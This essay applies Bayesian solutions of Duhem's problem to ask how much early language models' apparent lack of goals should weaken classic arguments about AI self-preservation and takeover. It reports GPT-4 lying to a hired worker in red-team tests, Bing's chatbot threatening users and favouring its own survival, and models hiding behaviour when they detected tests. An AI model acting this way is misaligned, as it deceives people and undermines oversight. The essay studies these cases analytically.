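# Dividing blame between the core claim and its auxiliary assumptions: a Bayesian look at AI risk arguments after language models

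## The surprise of language models and the problem of placing blame

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger humanity predate current AI systems. Writers of the 2000s and early 2010s held that a sufficiently capable AI will tend to pursue goals of its own unless someone prevents it, and that those goals could easily bring it into conflict with people. From about 2020 to 2023, developers released language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 that take in text and produce more of it. These models were capable across a wide range of tasks but showed little sign of pursuing any goals. Some observers took this as a failed prediction and lost confidence in the arguments. Others replied that the arguments were never about text predictors.

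The dispute is an instance of the Duhem problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. When a prediction drawn from several hypotheses fails, logic alone does not settle which of them is false. Since the late 1970s, some philosophers of science have applied Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, to this problem. Their methods let us estimate how much of the blame should fall on the core claim that capable AI tends towards goals of its own, and how much on the assumption that language models were a fair test of that claim.

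### The classic argument

In outline the argument has four steps:

1. Developers will build very capable AI systems, and such systems will choose their actions so as to bring about some goal.
2. High capability does not guarantee a goal that people would approve of.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, to guard the goal against alteration and to gather resources.
4. People need those resources too, and may want to switch the system off. Its plans therefore conflict with theirs, and if it is capable enough, its plans win.

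The claim about self-preservation and resources owes most to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), whose *The Basic AI Drives* appeared in a conference volume in early 2008. The transcript of the accompanying lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so by its own measure almost any action that keeps it running is better than one that doesn't. For the same reason, it has cause to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources from whoever holds them. Omohundro claimed this for every architecture, including neural networks and theorem provers, arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn its fuel. A system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove such inconsistencies,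 and ends up close to the rational agent of economics, which maximises a single measure of value.

Such an agent needs no malice to be dangerous. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* that indifference is enough, because humans are made of matter that a powerful AI could use for something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its standard vocabulary in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis restates Omohundro's point that some means serve nearly every end. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument* reconstructs the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and lists a third thesis alongside these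 two, that a superintelligence could control any resource on earth, including humans. From these theses, Bostrom concluded that human extinction is a plausible default outcome.

The step from capability to goal pursuit got less argument than the rest. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that acts to accomplish a goal. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and stated the convergence thesis for agents that already have final goals. Definitions like these assume much of the goal pursuit they are used to explain. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, that humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. The claim was also about tendencies, since Omohundro's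 "drives", in the definition Bostrom quotes, are tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". A claim about tendencies can survive exceptions, so it is harder to say what evidence would count against it.

### What the language models did

A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Early ones did a single job, such as translation or judging whether a review was favourable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could add numbers, summarise, answer questions, write essays and poems, and hold a conversation when prompted with a description of the task or a few examples of it. Burden and colleagues describe models of this type as the first to approach general-purpose systems. They also deny that the models have intentions. In their view, a model in the middle of a conversation is not trying to converse and only continues the text in the way its training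 makes likely. This observation about goals does not depend on their further claim that such models merely parrot what they have read. GPT-4, released in 2023, was much more capable, but in ordinary use it too produced text only in response to a prompt and then stopped.

The language models of 2023 did not resemble the chess robot. They had much of the general competence that had been anticipated, but without the resistance to being switched off and the drive to acquire resources that were expected to come with it. This surprise bears on what a reasonable person should have concluded in 2023. By 2026, however, language models work as agents and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so that conclusion has to be reassessed against the newer evidence.

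The LessWrong post *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes a view that was increasingly common on the forum, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. On this view, language models had not refuted Yudkowsky's account of AI, but any good reasoner should now believe it somewhat less, and only the size of the reduction was in doubt. The post questions this view, arguing that nobody can say how strongly an observation counts without first working out in detail what each hypothesis would lead one to expect. That seems right, and it shows that the common view is incomplete. Yudkowsky's account combined several claims, and a lower probability for the combination does not determine how the probability of each claim changes.

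### Duhem's problem

Duhem had noticed the same gap in physics. Duhem (1954), in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book first published in French in the 1900s, describes how Newton and his followers thought that light consists of tiny projectiles. Their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. The physicist Arago, among others, declared the projectile theory refuted. Duhem objected that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the projectiles, and that one of those assumptions might be false instead. An experiment of this kind shows that something in the group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer the seat of the illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker,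 who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, distinguishes hypotheses that observations can refute directly from those that can't be tested alone. Under Kepler's first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so enough sightings of a planet off its ellipse would refute the law directly. Newton's first law of motion yields no observable prediction until one adds other laws and assumptions about the bodies concerned. The core claim about AI is like Newton's law. It concerns AI that is capable enough, but it doesn't specify how capable that is or which kinds of program can reach that point. It has consequences for GPT-3 only when combined with an assumption about language models.

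A simple rule for placing blame would have worked badly in astronomy. In the 1840s the orbit of Uranus disagreed with Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were seven planets, and calculated where an eighth must be. Observers found Neptune in 1846, less than one degree from the predicted place. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, by less than an eightieth of a degree per century, and Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915, and this time the core theory had to be given up. Gillies remarks that the two anomalies had looked very similar at the outset.

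Duhem thought that scientists settle such cases by "good sense", a trained judgement that logic cannot supply. The physicist Biot, who had spent years defending the projectile theory by adjusting its assumptions, gave it up after Foucault's result, and in Duhem's opinion he would have lacked good sense had he held out longer. In the middle of the twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street and fails to see any can revise the belief about the houses, about what brick looks like, or about which street this is, or can even conclude that they are hallucinating. With large enough changes elsewhere, any belief can survive any experience. Quine thought some revisions more sensible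 than others. He held that people prefer the change that disturbs the fewest of their central beliefs, but he regarded this preference as a matter of human psychology and convenience.

The Quine–Duhem thesis grew out of these two positions. In its strong form, it claims that no principle can divide the blame at all. Gershman (2019) states it that way, as the view that the problem of assigning credit and blame among hypotheses is insoluble. Duhem himself claimed less, since he denied only that logic could divide the blame. The difference matters for AI because, if the strong thesis is correct, there are no grounds for criticizing either someone who abandoned the core claim in 2023 or someone who kept it and dismissed language models as a bad test, and argument between them is pointless. Gershman lists the philosophers who developed the Bayesian alternative, including Dorling in 1979, Howson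 and Urbach, and Strevens in 2001. They all try to replace good sense with arithmetic, or at least to show what good sense is tracking.

### Bayes' theorem and a flat cake

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities. Suppose a baker tries a new recipe in the oven of a rented apartment, and the cake comes out flat. Beforehand, the baker gave probability 0.9 to the recipe being right and 0.6 to the oven being sound, and considered the two independent. If both are fine, one cake in ten still comes out flat. If either or both are at fault, eight in ten do.

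The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The probability of the evidence on the supposition that the hypothesis is true is a likelihood. Bayes' theorem connects them, with the upright bar standing for "given":

P(right | flat) = P(flat | right) × P(right) / P(flat)

The same equation holds for the recipe being wrong. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(flat), which is usually the awkward term, and gives the odds form of the theorem. The odds of a hypothesis, o, are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9.

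o(right | flat) = o(right) × P(flat | right) / P(flat | wrong)

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. The evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis if the factor is above 1 and lowers it if the factor is below 1.

If the recipe is right, the probability that the cake fails is 0.38, the sum of the probabilities that it fails in a sound oven (0.6 × 0.1) and in a faulty one (0.4 × 0.8). If the recipe is wrong, the probability is 0.8 whether or not the oven is sound. We calculate the probability of failure given a sound or faulty oven the same way, using the recipe's prior instead of the oven's.

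| | Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood if in order | Likelihood if at fault | Bayes factor | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 4.28 | 0.81 |
| Oven | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.2125 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Both hypotheses lose probability, but one loses much more than the other. The baker should still think the recipe is probably right but should now think the oven is probably faulty, even though the flat cake contradicted only the combination of the two, and logic alone can't determine which to blame. A baker who trusted the oven but got the recipe from a stranger should think the recipe is probably wrong and the oven is probably fine.

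The kind of failure also matters. Suppose the crust had been black and the middle raw, which depends on the oven and not on the quantities in the recipe. That result is equally likely whether the recipe is right or wrong, so the Bayes factor for the recipe is exactly 1. The probability that the recipe is right stays at 0.9, and all the blame falls on the oven.

According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, one can often set priors aside and argue only about likelihoods. This fails in a Duhem problem, because the likelihood under one hypothesis depends on the prior of the other. If the baker's prior that the oven worked had been 0.95, the likelihood of a flat cake from a correct recipe would have been 0.135 instead of 0.38, and the probability that the recipe was correct would have fallen to 0.60.

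The same post warns against counting dependent evidence twice, and the warning applies directly to language models. If the baker uses the rented oven again and gets a second flat cake, confidence in the recipe should be 0.79, because an oven that is probably faulty was likely to spoil the second cake too. Multiplying by 0.475 again would wrongly put it at 0.67. GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from broadly the same method, so anyone who suspects after GPT-3 that the method made for a poor test has little reason to treat GPT-4's lack of goals as new evidence against the core claim.

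If the baker next uses a friend's oven, trusted at 0.95, and that cake is flat too, the probability that the recipe is good drops from 0.81 to 0.42. A third flat cake, from another equally trusted oven, lowers it to 0.11, so a baker who still blames the ovens is ignoring the evidence.

Defenders of the core claim can end up in the same position. Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that an AI with hostile goals would behave well for as long as people could still stop it. That may be true, but if defenders explain every harmless system this way, no harmless system could ever count against their claim. The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished two ways of protecting a theory's core. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* summarizes it, a change to the surrounding assumptions is progressive if it leads to a new prediction, as adding an eighth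 planet did, and degenerate if it only removes the conflict with the evidence. Lakatos never said how to measure degeneration or how much of it is enough to reject a theory.

In the case of AI, the core claim is the recipe, and the assumption that language models were a fair test is the oven. When the models turned out capable and without evident goals, how much probability should each have lost? And at what priors is it reasonable, rather than dogmatic, to keep believing the core claim after such a surprise?

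## Stating the core claim, the auxiliary and the evidence

How much the surprise should lower confidence in the core claim depends partly on how one separates the claim, the assumption and the evidence. The core claim, C from here on, is that sufficiently capable AI tends to pursue goals of its own unless someone prevents it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make nearly the same claim in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things, where wanting an outcome means reliably steering the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. Wanting in this sense is close to agency, which means choosing actions over time to bring about a goal across changing circumstances, and neither requires feelings.

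The evidence, E, is that the language models of 2020 to 2023 were broadly capable yet showed no lasting goals of their own. E does not rule out that they had goals nobody saw.

An auxiliary assumption has to connect C with E, and there is more than one way to write it.

### Where to cut the argument

Suppose the auxiliary is that any system as capable as GPT-4 will show goals of its own. This implies the prediction without C, so E refutes the auxiliary directly. Someone who considered C and the auxiliary independent could assign C a probability of 0.8 both before and after learning E.

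But the two hypotheses are related. Anyone who expected goals in a system like GPT-4 probably expected them because they believed C. Suppose a person gives this auxiliary a probability of 0.6 if C is true and 0.1 if C is false. The chance that the auxiliary fails is then 0.4 if C is true and 0.9 if it is false. The Bayes factor is 0.44, and the probability of C falls from 0.8 to 0.64. It falls only because the auxiliary's probability depends on whether C is true. This version of the argument doesn't help anyone choose the 0.6 and the 0.1. Those numbers depend on whether GPT-4 was capable enough, whether its training could produce goals, and whether anyone would have noticed them, but this version doesn't treat those questions separately.

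One could also move the sentence about GPT-4 into the core, and E would then refute the core. Whether E refutes the core or leaves it untouched therefore depends on which hypothesis contains that sentence. The classic argument supports neither extreme, because it gives no threshold for judging GPT-4.

It is better to define the auxiliary, A, as the assumption that the language models of 2020 to 2023 were a fair test of C. Neither A nor C alone predicts that these models would show goals, because a fair test of a false claim should come out negative, and C doesn't mention language models. Together they imply that the models should have shown goals, which makes E very improbable, though not impossible, since C is only a claim about tendencies. If A is false, E should be about equally probable whether or not C is true, just as the baker could learn nothing about the recipe from the burnt crust.

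For the test to be fair, four things had to hold:

1. The models were capable enough for C to apply to them.
2. Learning to predict text is a kind of training that can instil goals.
3. Chat left room for goals to affect what the models did.
4. Observers would have noticed any goals that were there.

A is false if even one of these fails, and each has had someone argue that it did.

### Whether the models were capable enough

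Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that language models fall short of the kind of AI described in the classic worry about AI risk. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and alignment means getting AI to pursue what people intend. According to Ruthenis, the worry generalises from humans, who model the world, plot in private and act to get what they want. Critics argued that language models contain no such plotter and that their training could never produce one. Ruthenis agrees with them about language models but rejects their conclusion that future AGI won't plot either.

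These three statements cannot all be true: (1) AGI will plot, (2) language models will become AGI if developers make them large enough, and (3) language models will not plot at any size. The critics rejected the first. Ruthenis keeps the first and third but rejects the second, concluding that language models are not "AGI-complete". Either choice is logically consistent, so this is Duhem's problem again.

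In Ruthenis's view, language models are safe for the same reason they are limited. A model a thousand times larger would still be harmless, but it would never make great scientific discoveries on its own, and removing that limit would also remove the safety. Systems built on language models have since gone well past the limits this forecast set. But developers have also changed how they train these systems, and Ruthenis's assurance covered only the training methods of 2023.

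One commenter replied that "nearly no data" was far too strong, because capability comes in degrees and the important question is how much goal pursuit a system needs to reach a given level of usefulness. Animals pursue goals all the time, and a trainer usually has to make a job serve an animal's own ends, such as getting food, before the animal will do it. AI as useful as GPT-4 could have been as goal-directed as a chimpanzee. It might have loved summarising novels for its own sake and used everything it knew about persuasion to get users to supply more of them. Instead, the models did what people asked and showed no such drive.

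Ruthenis answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city nearby. The puppy grows up loyal, but its loyalty is no evidence about whether the city plans to wipe out the tribe. The commenter found the comparison weak because the models, unlike a puppy, can do intellectual work. The commenter was encouraged less by the models' pleasant manners than by how easily people could steer them.

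The commenter has the stronger argument. Calling the models almost no evidence amounts to giving A a probability near zero, and the puppy story assumes rather than shows that language models and AGI have as little in common as a pet and a government. Someone could reasonably have believed that in 2023, but hardly with near certainty, because nobody knew how developers would build AGI. A review posted later beneath Ruthenis's essay makes the related point that fairly simple and generic methods had performed well on many different tasks, which suggests that they capture at least some of what makes the human brain general.

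None of this shows that the models *were* capable enough. C is most plausible for long and difficult projects, where a system can succeed only if it keeps returning to the same target after obstacles that nobody foresaw. A system that does this already wants something in Yudkowsky and Soares's behavioural sense. The models of 2023 were poor at such projects. On this account, their lack of goals and their weakness at long tasks are nearly the same fact, and their skill at essays and exams is much weaker evidence about C than it seems.

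Even so, the goal in such a project may come from the user's instructions. A system that pursues whatever goal a person gives it, and drops that goal when told to, has agency but lacks goals of its own, which C requires.

### Whether predicting text can instil goals

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that this kind of training produces goals at all. To build a chatbot, developers place a hidden script before the conversation that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The model then continues the script, in which the assistant is a character. Shanahan and colleagues use "simulator" to mean the model together with the procedure that picks each word from its predictions. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or aims, though a character may appear to have them.

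Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. If a character's goals work the same way, they last only as long as the text that supports them.

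This explanation can blame A instead of C only if C allows exceptions. Omohundro claimed that his drives would arise in every architecture, and if capability brings goals however a system acquires it, then a highly capable text predictor without goals is evidence against C itself. Reading C as allowing such exceptions is fair, since C is a claim about tendencies, but it makes C weaker than Omohundro's claim.

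Prediction also may not exclude goals. Much of the text used to train language models records people making decisions, and the review beneath Ruthenis's essay points out that a system might learn to predict such text by developing some agency of its own. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. They allow that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down once developers train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. Their account therefore fits the original GPT-3 better than the GPT-4 that the public used.

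C applies "unless someone prevents it", but prevention can explain little of E. Perhaps the developers had prevented it with that further training, which taught their chatbots to be helpful and polite, but the original GPT-3 had no training of that kind and showed no lasting goals either. Shanahan and colleagues also cite 2022 experiments by Perez and others in which some forms of training on human ratings made models *more* likely to express a wish for self-preservation.

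### Whether goals had room to show, and whether anyone would have seen them

A chatbot that can only produce text has few ways to gather resources or resist a shutdown. The reviewer of Ruthenis's essay lists the conditions under which the classic theories predict disaster: people give an AI a goal too complex to specify exactly, the AI has to act in situations that its developers could not simulate well and where a mistake could be catastrophic, and it is capable enough to make such a mistake. No AI system at the time of the review met all these conditions, so the reviewer thinks the same theories also predict the fairly good behaviour that people had seen.

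This defends the further claim that advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe (D) better than it defends C, because goals can show in small ways long before anyone is in danger. A model with aims of its own could have steered conversations towards them, and with millions of people using chatbots, someone should have noticed a consistent pattern.

Before GPT-4's release, testers did give it more freedom to act. The system card, a safety report that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, describes tests by the Alignment Research Center, an independent group. The testers connected early versions of GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, and gave it tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current one and carrying out a phishing attack. They found the model ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.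 In one exchange, the model needed a hired worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

These results support E less than they seem to. The testers supplied the goals and measured whether the model could achieve them, which shows little about whether it would have pursued such goals unprompted. The failures are better evidence that the models were too weak to be a fair test. The lie to the worker shows that the model could choose deception as a means to a goal the testers had set.

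Yudkowsky and Soares think that observers could easily have missed goals. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also from the supplement to their book, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train a model to imitate people and then to present itself as a friendly assistant, repeating the process until it produces friendly answers. Its description of itself as friendly is then little evidence of what is going on inside, just as a model that plays a grizzled sea captain doesn't become one. They argue that many different goals would lead an AI to behave helpfully in ordinary conditions, so one should look at how it behaves in strange and stressful ones.

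Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the company Mechanize reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that one could argue this way about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot. They add that a theory compatible with every observation is unfalsifiable.

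The comparison is only partly fair. People dismiss the poisoning theory because they know a great deal about coworkers in general, but the general tendencies of capable AI are in dispute. The coworker also hasn't been repeatedly trained to hand out cookies. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that noise doesn't support C. If a model would talk in the same friendly way with or without hidden goals, the Bayes factor for its talk is 1, and the talk shouldn't change our belief in C.

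The argument from noise is also narrower than it appears. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one that has stranger drives, and both have goals. For C, the important contrast is between an AI with goals of its own and one without any. Training a model on friendly answers makes its statements about itself nearly useless as evidence, but E rests more on how models behave, and on base models that had no such training.

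Later work makes concealment more plausible. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't ask models about their motives, because safety training may teach them to deny any motive for self-preservation. Instead, it gives a model the same decision about a software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor, and measures how often the role changes the answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, cites a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Some models could detect when they were being tested, and behaved innocently to pass tests they would otherwise have failed.

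Those models came after the period that E covers. The models of 2020 to 2023 would have needed considerable foresight to hide goals deliberately, and that is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too weak to have goals. A defender of C can hold that one explanation or the other is true, but support for one tends to weaken the other. The conflict disappears if the models weren't deliberately hiding anything and training had covered up whatever was there.

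### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, and some early testers got replies that seemed to express goals. The chatbot often called itself Sydney, its code name during development. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insisted the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to change their attitude. Marvin von Hagen, a user who had published its confidential instructions, asked what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his post and described him as a threat. Shanahan and colleagues quote another reply, in which it told him that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

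The best-known case is a two-hour conversation that the journalist Kevin Roose described in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that it loved Roose and urged him to leave his wife. He answered that he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but the chatbot kept returning to love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it listed things to consider and supplied links, then wrote again that it loved him.

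Sydney's behavior looks a good deal like wanting as Yudkowsky and Soares define it. The chatbot's output kept moving toward the same outcome even though the conversation changed direction several times. This is an apparent counterexample to the claim that the models of this period never showed anything resembling a goal.

There are reasons to think it was not a lasting goal of the model's own. Roose had introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the desires a person represses, and had asked the chatbot to describe its own without any filter. The chatbot warned that its answer was "not the real me". Microsoft (2023), in *The new Bing & Edge*, attributed such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to its tendency to mirror the tone of the questions. Microsoft had a commercial interest in a harmless explanation, but this one fits how the models work.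 Each reply continues the whole conversation so far, so an hour of pleading makes more pleading likely. By Roose's account, he could have cleared the log and started again. The chatbot could only talk, so the episode can't show what it would have done if it had been able to act in other ways.

The chatbot's threats are harder to dismiss than its declarations of love, because several unconnected testers received threats, often after asking about the chatbot's rules or publishing them. Something in the model or its instructions made threats likely across conversations. Still, this doesn't show that the chatbot had a plan, since a person can lose their temper whenever a certain topic comes up without having one. Nobody found the chatbot pursuing a goal from one conversation in another.

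E therefore still holds, but only because it specifies goals that are lasting and the model's own. Someone who thinks an hour's persistence is enough should regard E as false of Bing, and should find the evidence less surprising given C. Shanahan and colleagues caution that, even if the whole episode was role-play, a character with an instinct for survival can do real harm when the chatbot playing it can send email or move money, and that it then matters little to the victim whether the chatbot was acting a part or acting for itself.

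### Two readers

Two imagined people will help show the effect of E. Their probabilities are illustrations, not estimates. Both people chose them before GPT-3 appeared, and for now both treat C and A as independent.

The first reader finds Omohundro and Bostrom persuasive and gives C a probability of 0.8, but doubts that a text-prediction program would reveal much about C and gives A only 0.5. The second reader notices how much of the classic argument rests on defining intelligence as goal pursuit, and gives C 0.3. This reader also thinks that if capability did bring goals, broadly capable language models would show them, and gives A 0.8. That is a confident position because A combines four conditions, each of which needs a probability of about 0.95 if they are independent and equally likely.

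| | C and A both true | C true, A false | C false, A true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second reader | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

E almost rules out the possibility that C and A are both true. The first reader had given that possibility a probability of 0.40 and the second 0.24, so the first had more reason to be surprised. But the first reader had also given substantial probability to the alternative that C is true and the models were a poor test, which E leaves open. The second had given that alternative only 0.06.

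The commenter who answered Ruthenis judged language models to be evidence, at about 1.5 or 2 to 1, that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goal pursuit. That question is narrower than C. A ratio of 2 to 1 against C would lower the first reader's probability from 0.8 to 0.67 and the second's from 0.3 to 0.18. But the two readers shouldn't use the same ratio, because the Bayes factor for C depends on how far each of them trusted the test. Other things being equal, E should be stronger evidence for the second reader, who trusted the test more.

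## Dorling's calculation and why rival views matter most

The baker's case showed that a failed prediction can damage one hypothesis far more than another. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling argued that this happens in real science too, and that scientists who seem to be shielding a favourite theory from the evidence may be reasoning correctly. His example was a discrepancy in the moon's motion. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reworked the example and found that he had partly misjudged it. Newton's theory survived mainly because its rivals couldn't explain the discrepancy either. Language models differ because people who doubted the core claim had little trouble explaining why a capable system would have no goals.

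### The moon's acceleration

The moon appears to speed up slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace used Newton's theory to calculate how large this effect should be. His answer matched the observations, and astronomers counted it as a triumph for Newton. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected answer no longer matched, but astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. The observations were the same throughout, so Dorling considered the episode close to a controlled experiment on how scientists respond to evidence for and against a theory.

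Laplace and Adams had both assumed that tidal friction and similar influences were too weak to matter. Astronomers had found this assumption plausible, but after Adams's correction they put the blame on it and decided that these influences did matter. They kept time by the earth's rotation, so anything slowing the earth down would make the moon seem to speed up. From the outside, their change of mind looks like an excuse made up to save Newton's theory.

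Dorling asked what an astronomer of the time should have concluded. He gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about friction a prior of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. He then needed the probability of the observed rate in each of four situations.

If Newton was right and friction was negligible, the observed rate could not occur. If friction did matter, its size was unknown, and Dorling gave it one chance in 20 of acting in the right direction and coming within 10% of the observed figure, whichever theory of gravity was true. If Newton was wrong and friction was negligible, some other theory of gravity had to produce the effect unaided. Most of the serious alternatives could not, because their equations, like Newton's, worked the same way forwards and backwards in time, which rules out a steady long-term speeding up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel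 did produce such an effect, but Laplace had shown that it would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling estimated that about one fiftieth of an astronomer's belief in alternatives to Newton would have gone to theories that gave an effect of roughly the right size, and he thought this generous. Multiplying that by one twentieth gives a probability of 0.001 for the observed rate in this case.

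| | Prior | Probability of the observed rate | Prior × that probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, friction negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, friction matters | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| Newton wrong, friction negligible | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Newton wrong, friction matters | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the assumption about friction falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The astronomers' reaction was therefore right, given beliefs like these. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, also reports Dorling's figures for the earlier period, when the prediction seemed to have succeeded. That apparent success would have raised Newton's theory to 0.996 and the assumption to 0.964. The probability that Newton was wrong would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.004, whereas the later failure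 raised it only from 0.1 to 0.103. Dorling concluded that a theory could go through a long run of failures like this one, with an occasional success, and still gain credibility overall.

### The two formulas

The same calculation works for any core claim C, auxiliary A and awkward result E, provided that three assumptions hold:

1. C and A are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other.
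2. C and A together rule out E.
3. If A is false, E is equally likely whether or not C is true.

We write q for the probability in the third assumption, that of E when A is false, which was 1/20 for the moon. The remaining input is the probability of E when C is false and A is true, or how strongly the alternatives to C predict E when A is true. Dividing this by q gives the rivals' share, r, so we can write the input as r × q. For the moon, r was 1/50.

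If C is true, E can happen only if A is false. If C is false, E can happen either way. So:

P(E | C) = q × P(not-A)

P(E | not-C) = r × q × P(A) + q × P(not-A)

The Bayes factor for C is the first line divided by the second. Every term contains q, so q cancels. Dividing what is left, top and bottom, by P(not-A) turns the prior of A into odds. With o′ for the odds after the evidence, the result is:

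o′(C) = o(C) / (1 + r × o(A))

The formula for A comes out the same way. If A is true, E can happen only if C is false, which gives P(E | A) = r × q × P(not-C). If A is false, the probability of E is simply q. Dividing one by the other gives:

o′(A) = r × P(not-C) × o(A)

With the moon's figures, the odds on Newton's theory fall from 9 to 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5), or 8.74, and the odds on the friction assumption fall from 1.5 to 0.02 × 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.003. Both results match the table.

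Dorling was surprised that q drops out of the formulas, so that the one chance in 20 has no effect on the answer. In 1979 he had thought that the lopsided result depended on the precision of astronomy, where a prediction can miss by a measurable amount. Precision matters when a prediction succeeds, because a vague prediction can come true by luck, but it makes no difference when a prediction fails. The formulas therefore apply just as well to a claim like C about AI, which predicts no numbers.

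The third assumption will not always hold. Dorling also describes cases where the result of a bad test is still informative about the theory, and cases where a failed prediction can raise belief in it.

### What decides how the blame falls

The more probable hypothesis can still take more of the blame. Dorling showed this by swapping the two priors, so that Newton's theory started at 0.6 and the assumption about friction at 0.9. The theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067. Dorling expected this to surprise most philosophers. When he tried 0.9 for the theory and 0.99 for the assumption, the theory fell to 0.75 and the assumption to 0.165.

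That last fall in the theory's probability is larger than it looks. The odds on Newton drop from 9 to about 3, and the probability that the theory is wrong rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Dorling points out that changes near the top of the probability scale are easy to miss, and recommends looking at odds instead.

In all three versions r is 1/50, which is why the probability of the assumption about friction falls so far. E is still surprising if C is false and A is true, so giving up C alone does little to explain E, while giving up A explains it readily. If the rivals to Newton's theory had made the observed rate as probable as friction did, r would have been 1. The probability of Newton's theory would then have fallen from 0.9 to 0.78, and that of the assumption from 0.6 to 0.13. The assumption would still have fallen further, but the odds on Newton's theory would have dropped by more than half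 instead of by 3%.

Dorling's contrasting examples come from Marx and Freud. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer under capitalism, but over the long run they grew richer. A follower could save the theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, such as that employers would not read Marx and change their behaviour. But Marx had to be nearly certain of such assumptions, or he could not have predicted a revolution. Almost every rival account of capitalism led people to expect rising living standards. If r is 1 and the auxiliary assumption has a probability of, say, 0.95, the odds on the theory fall to a twentieth of what they were.

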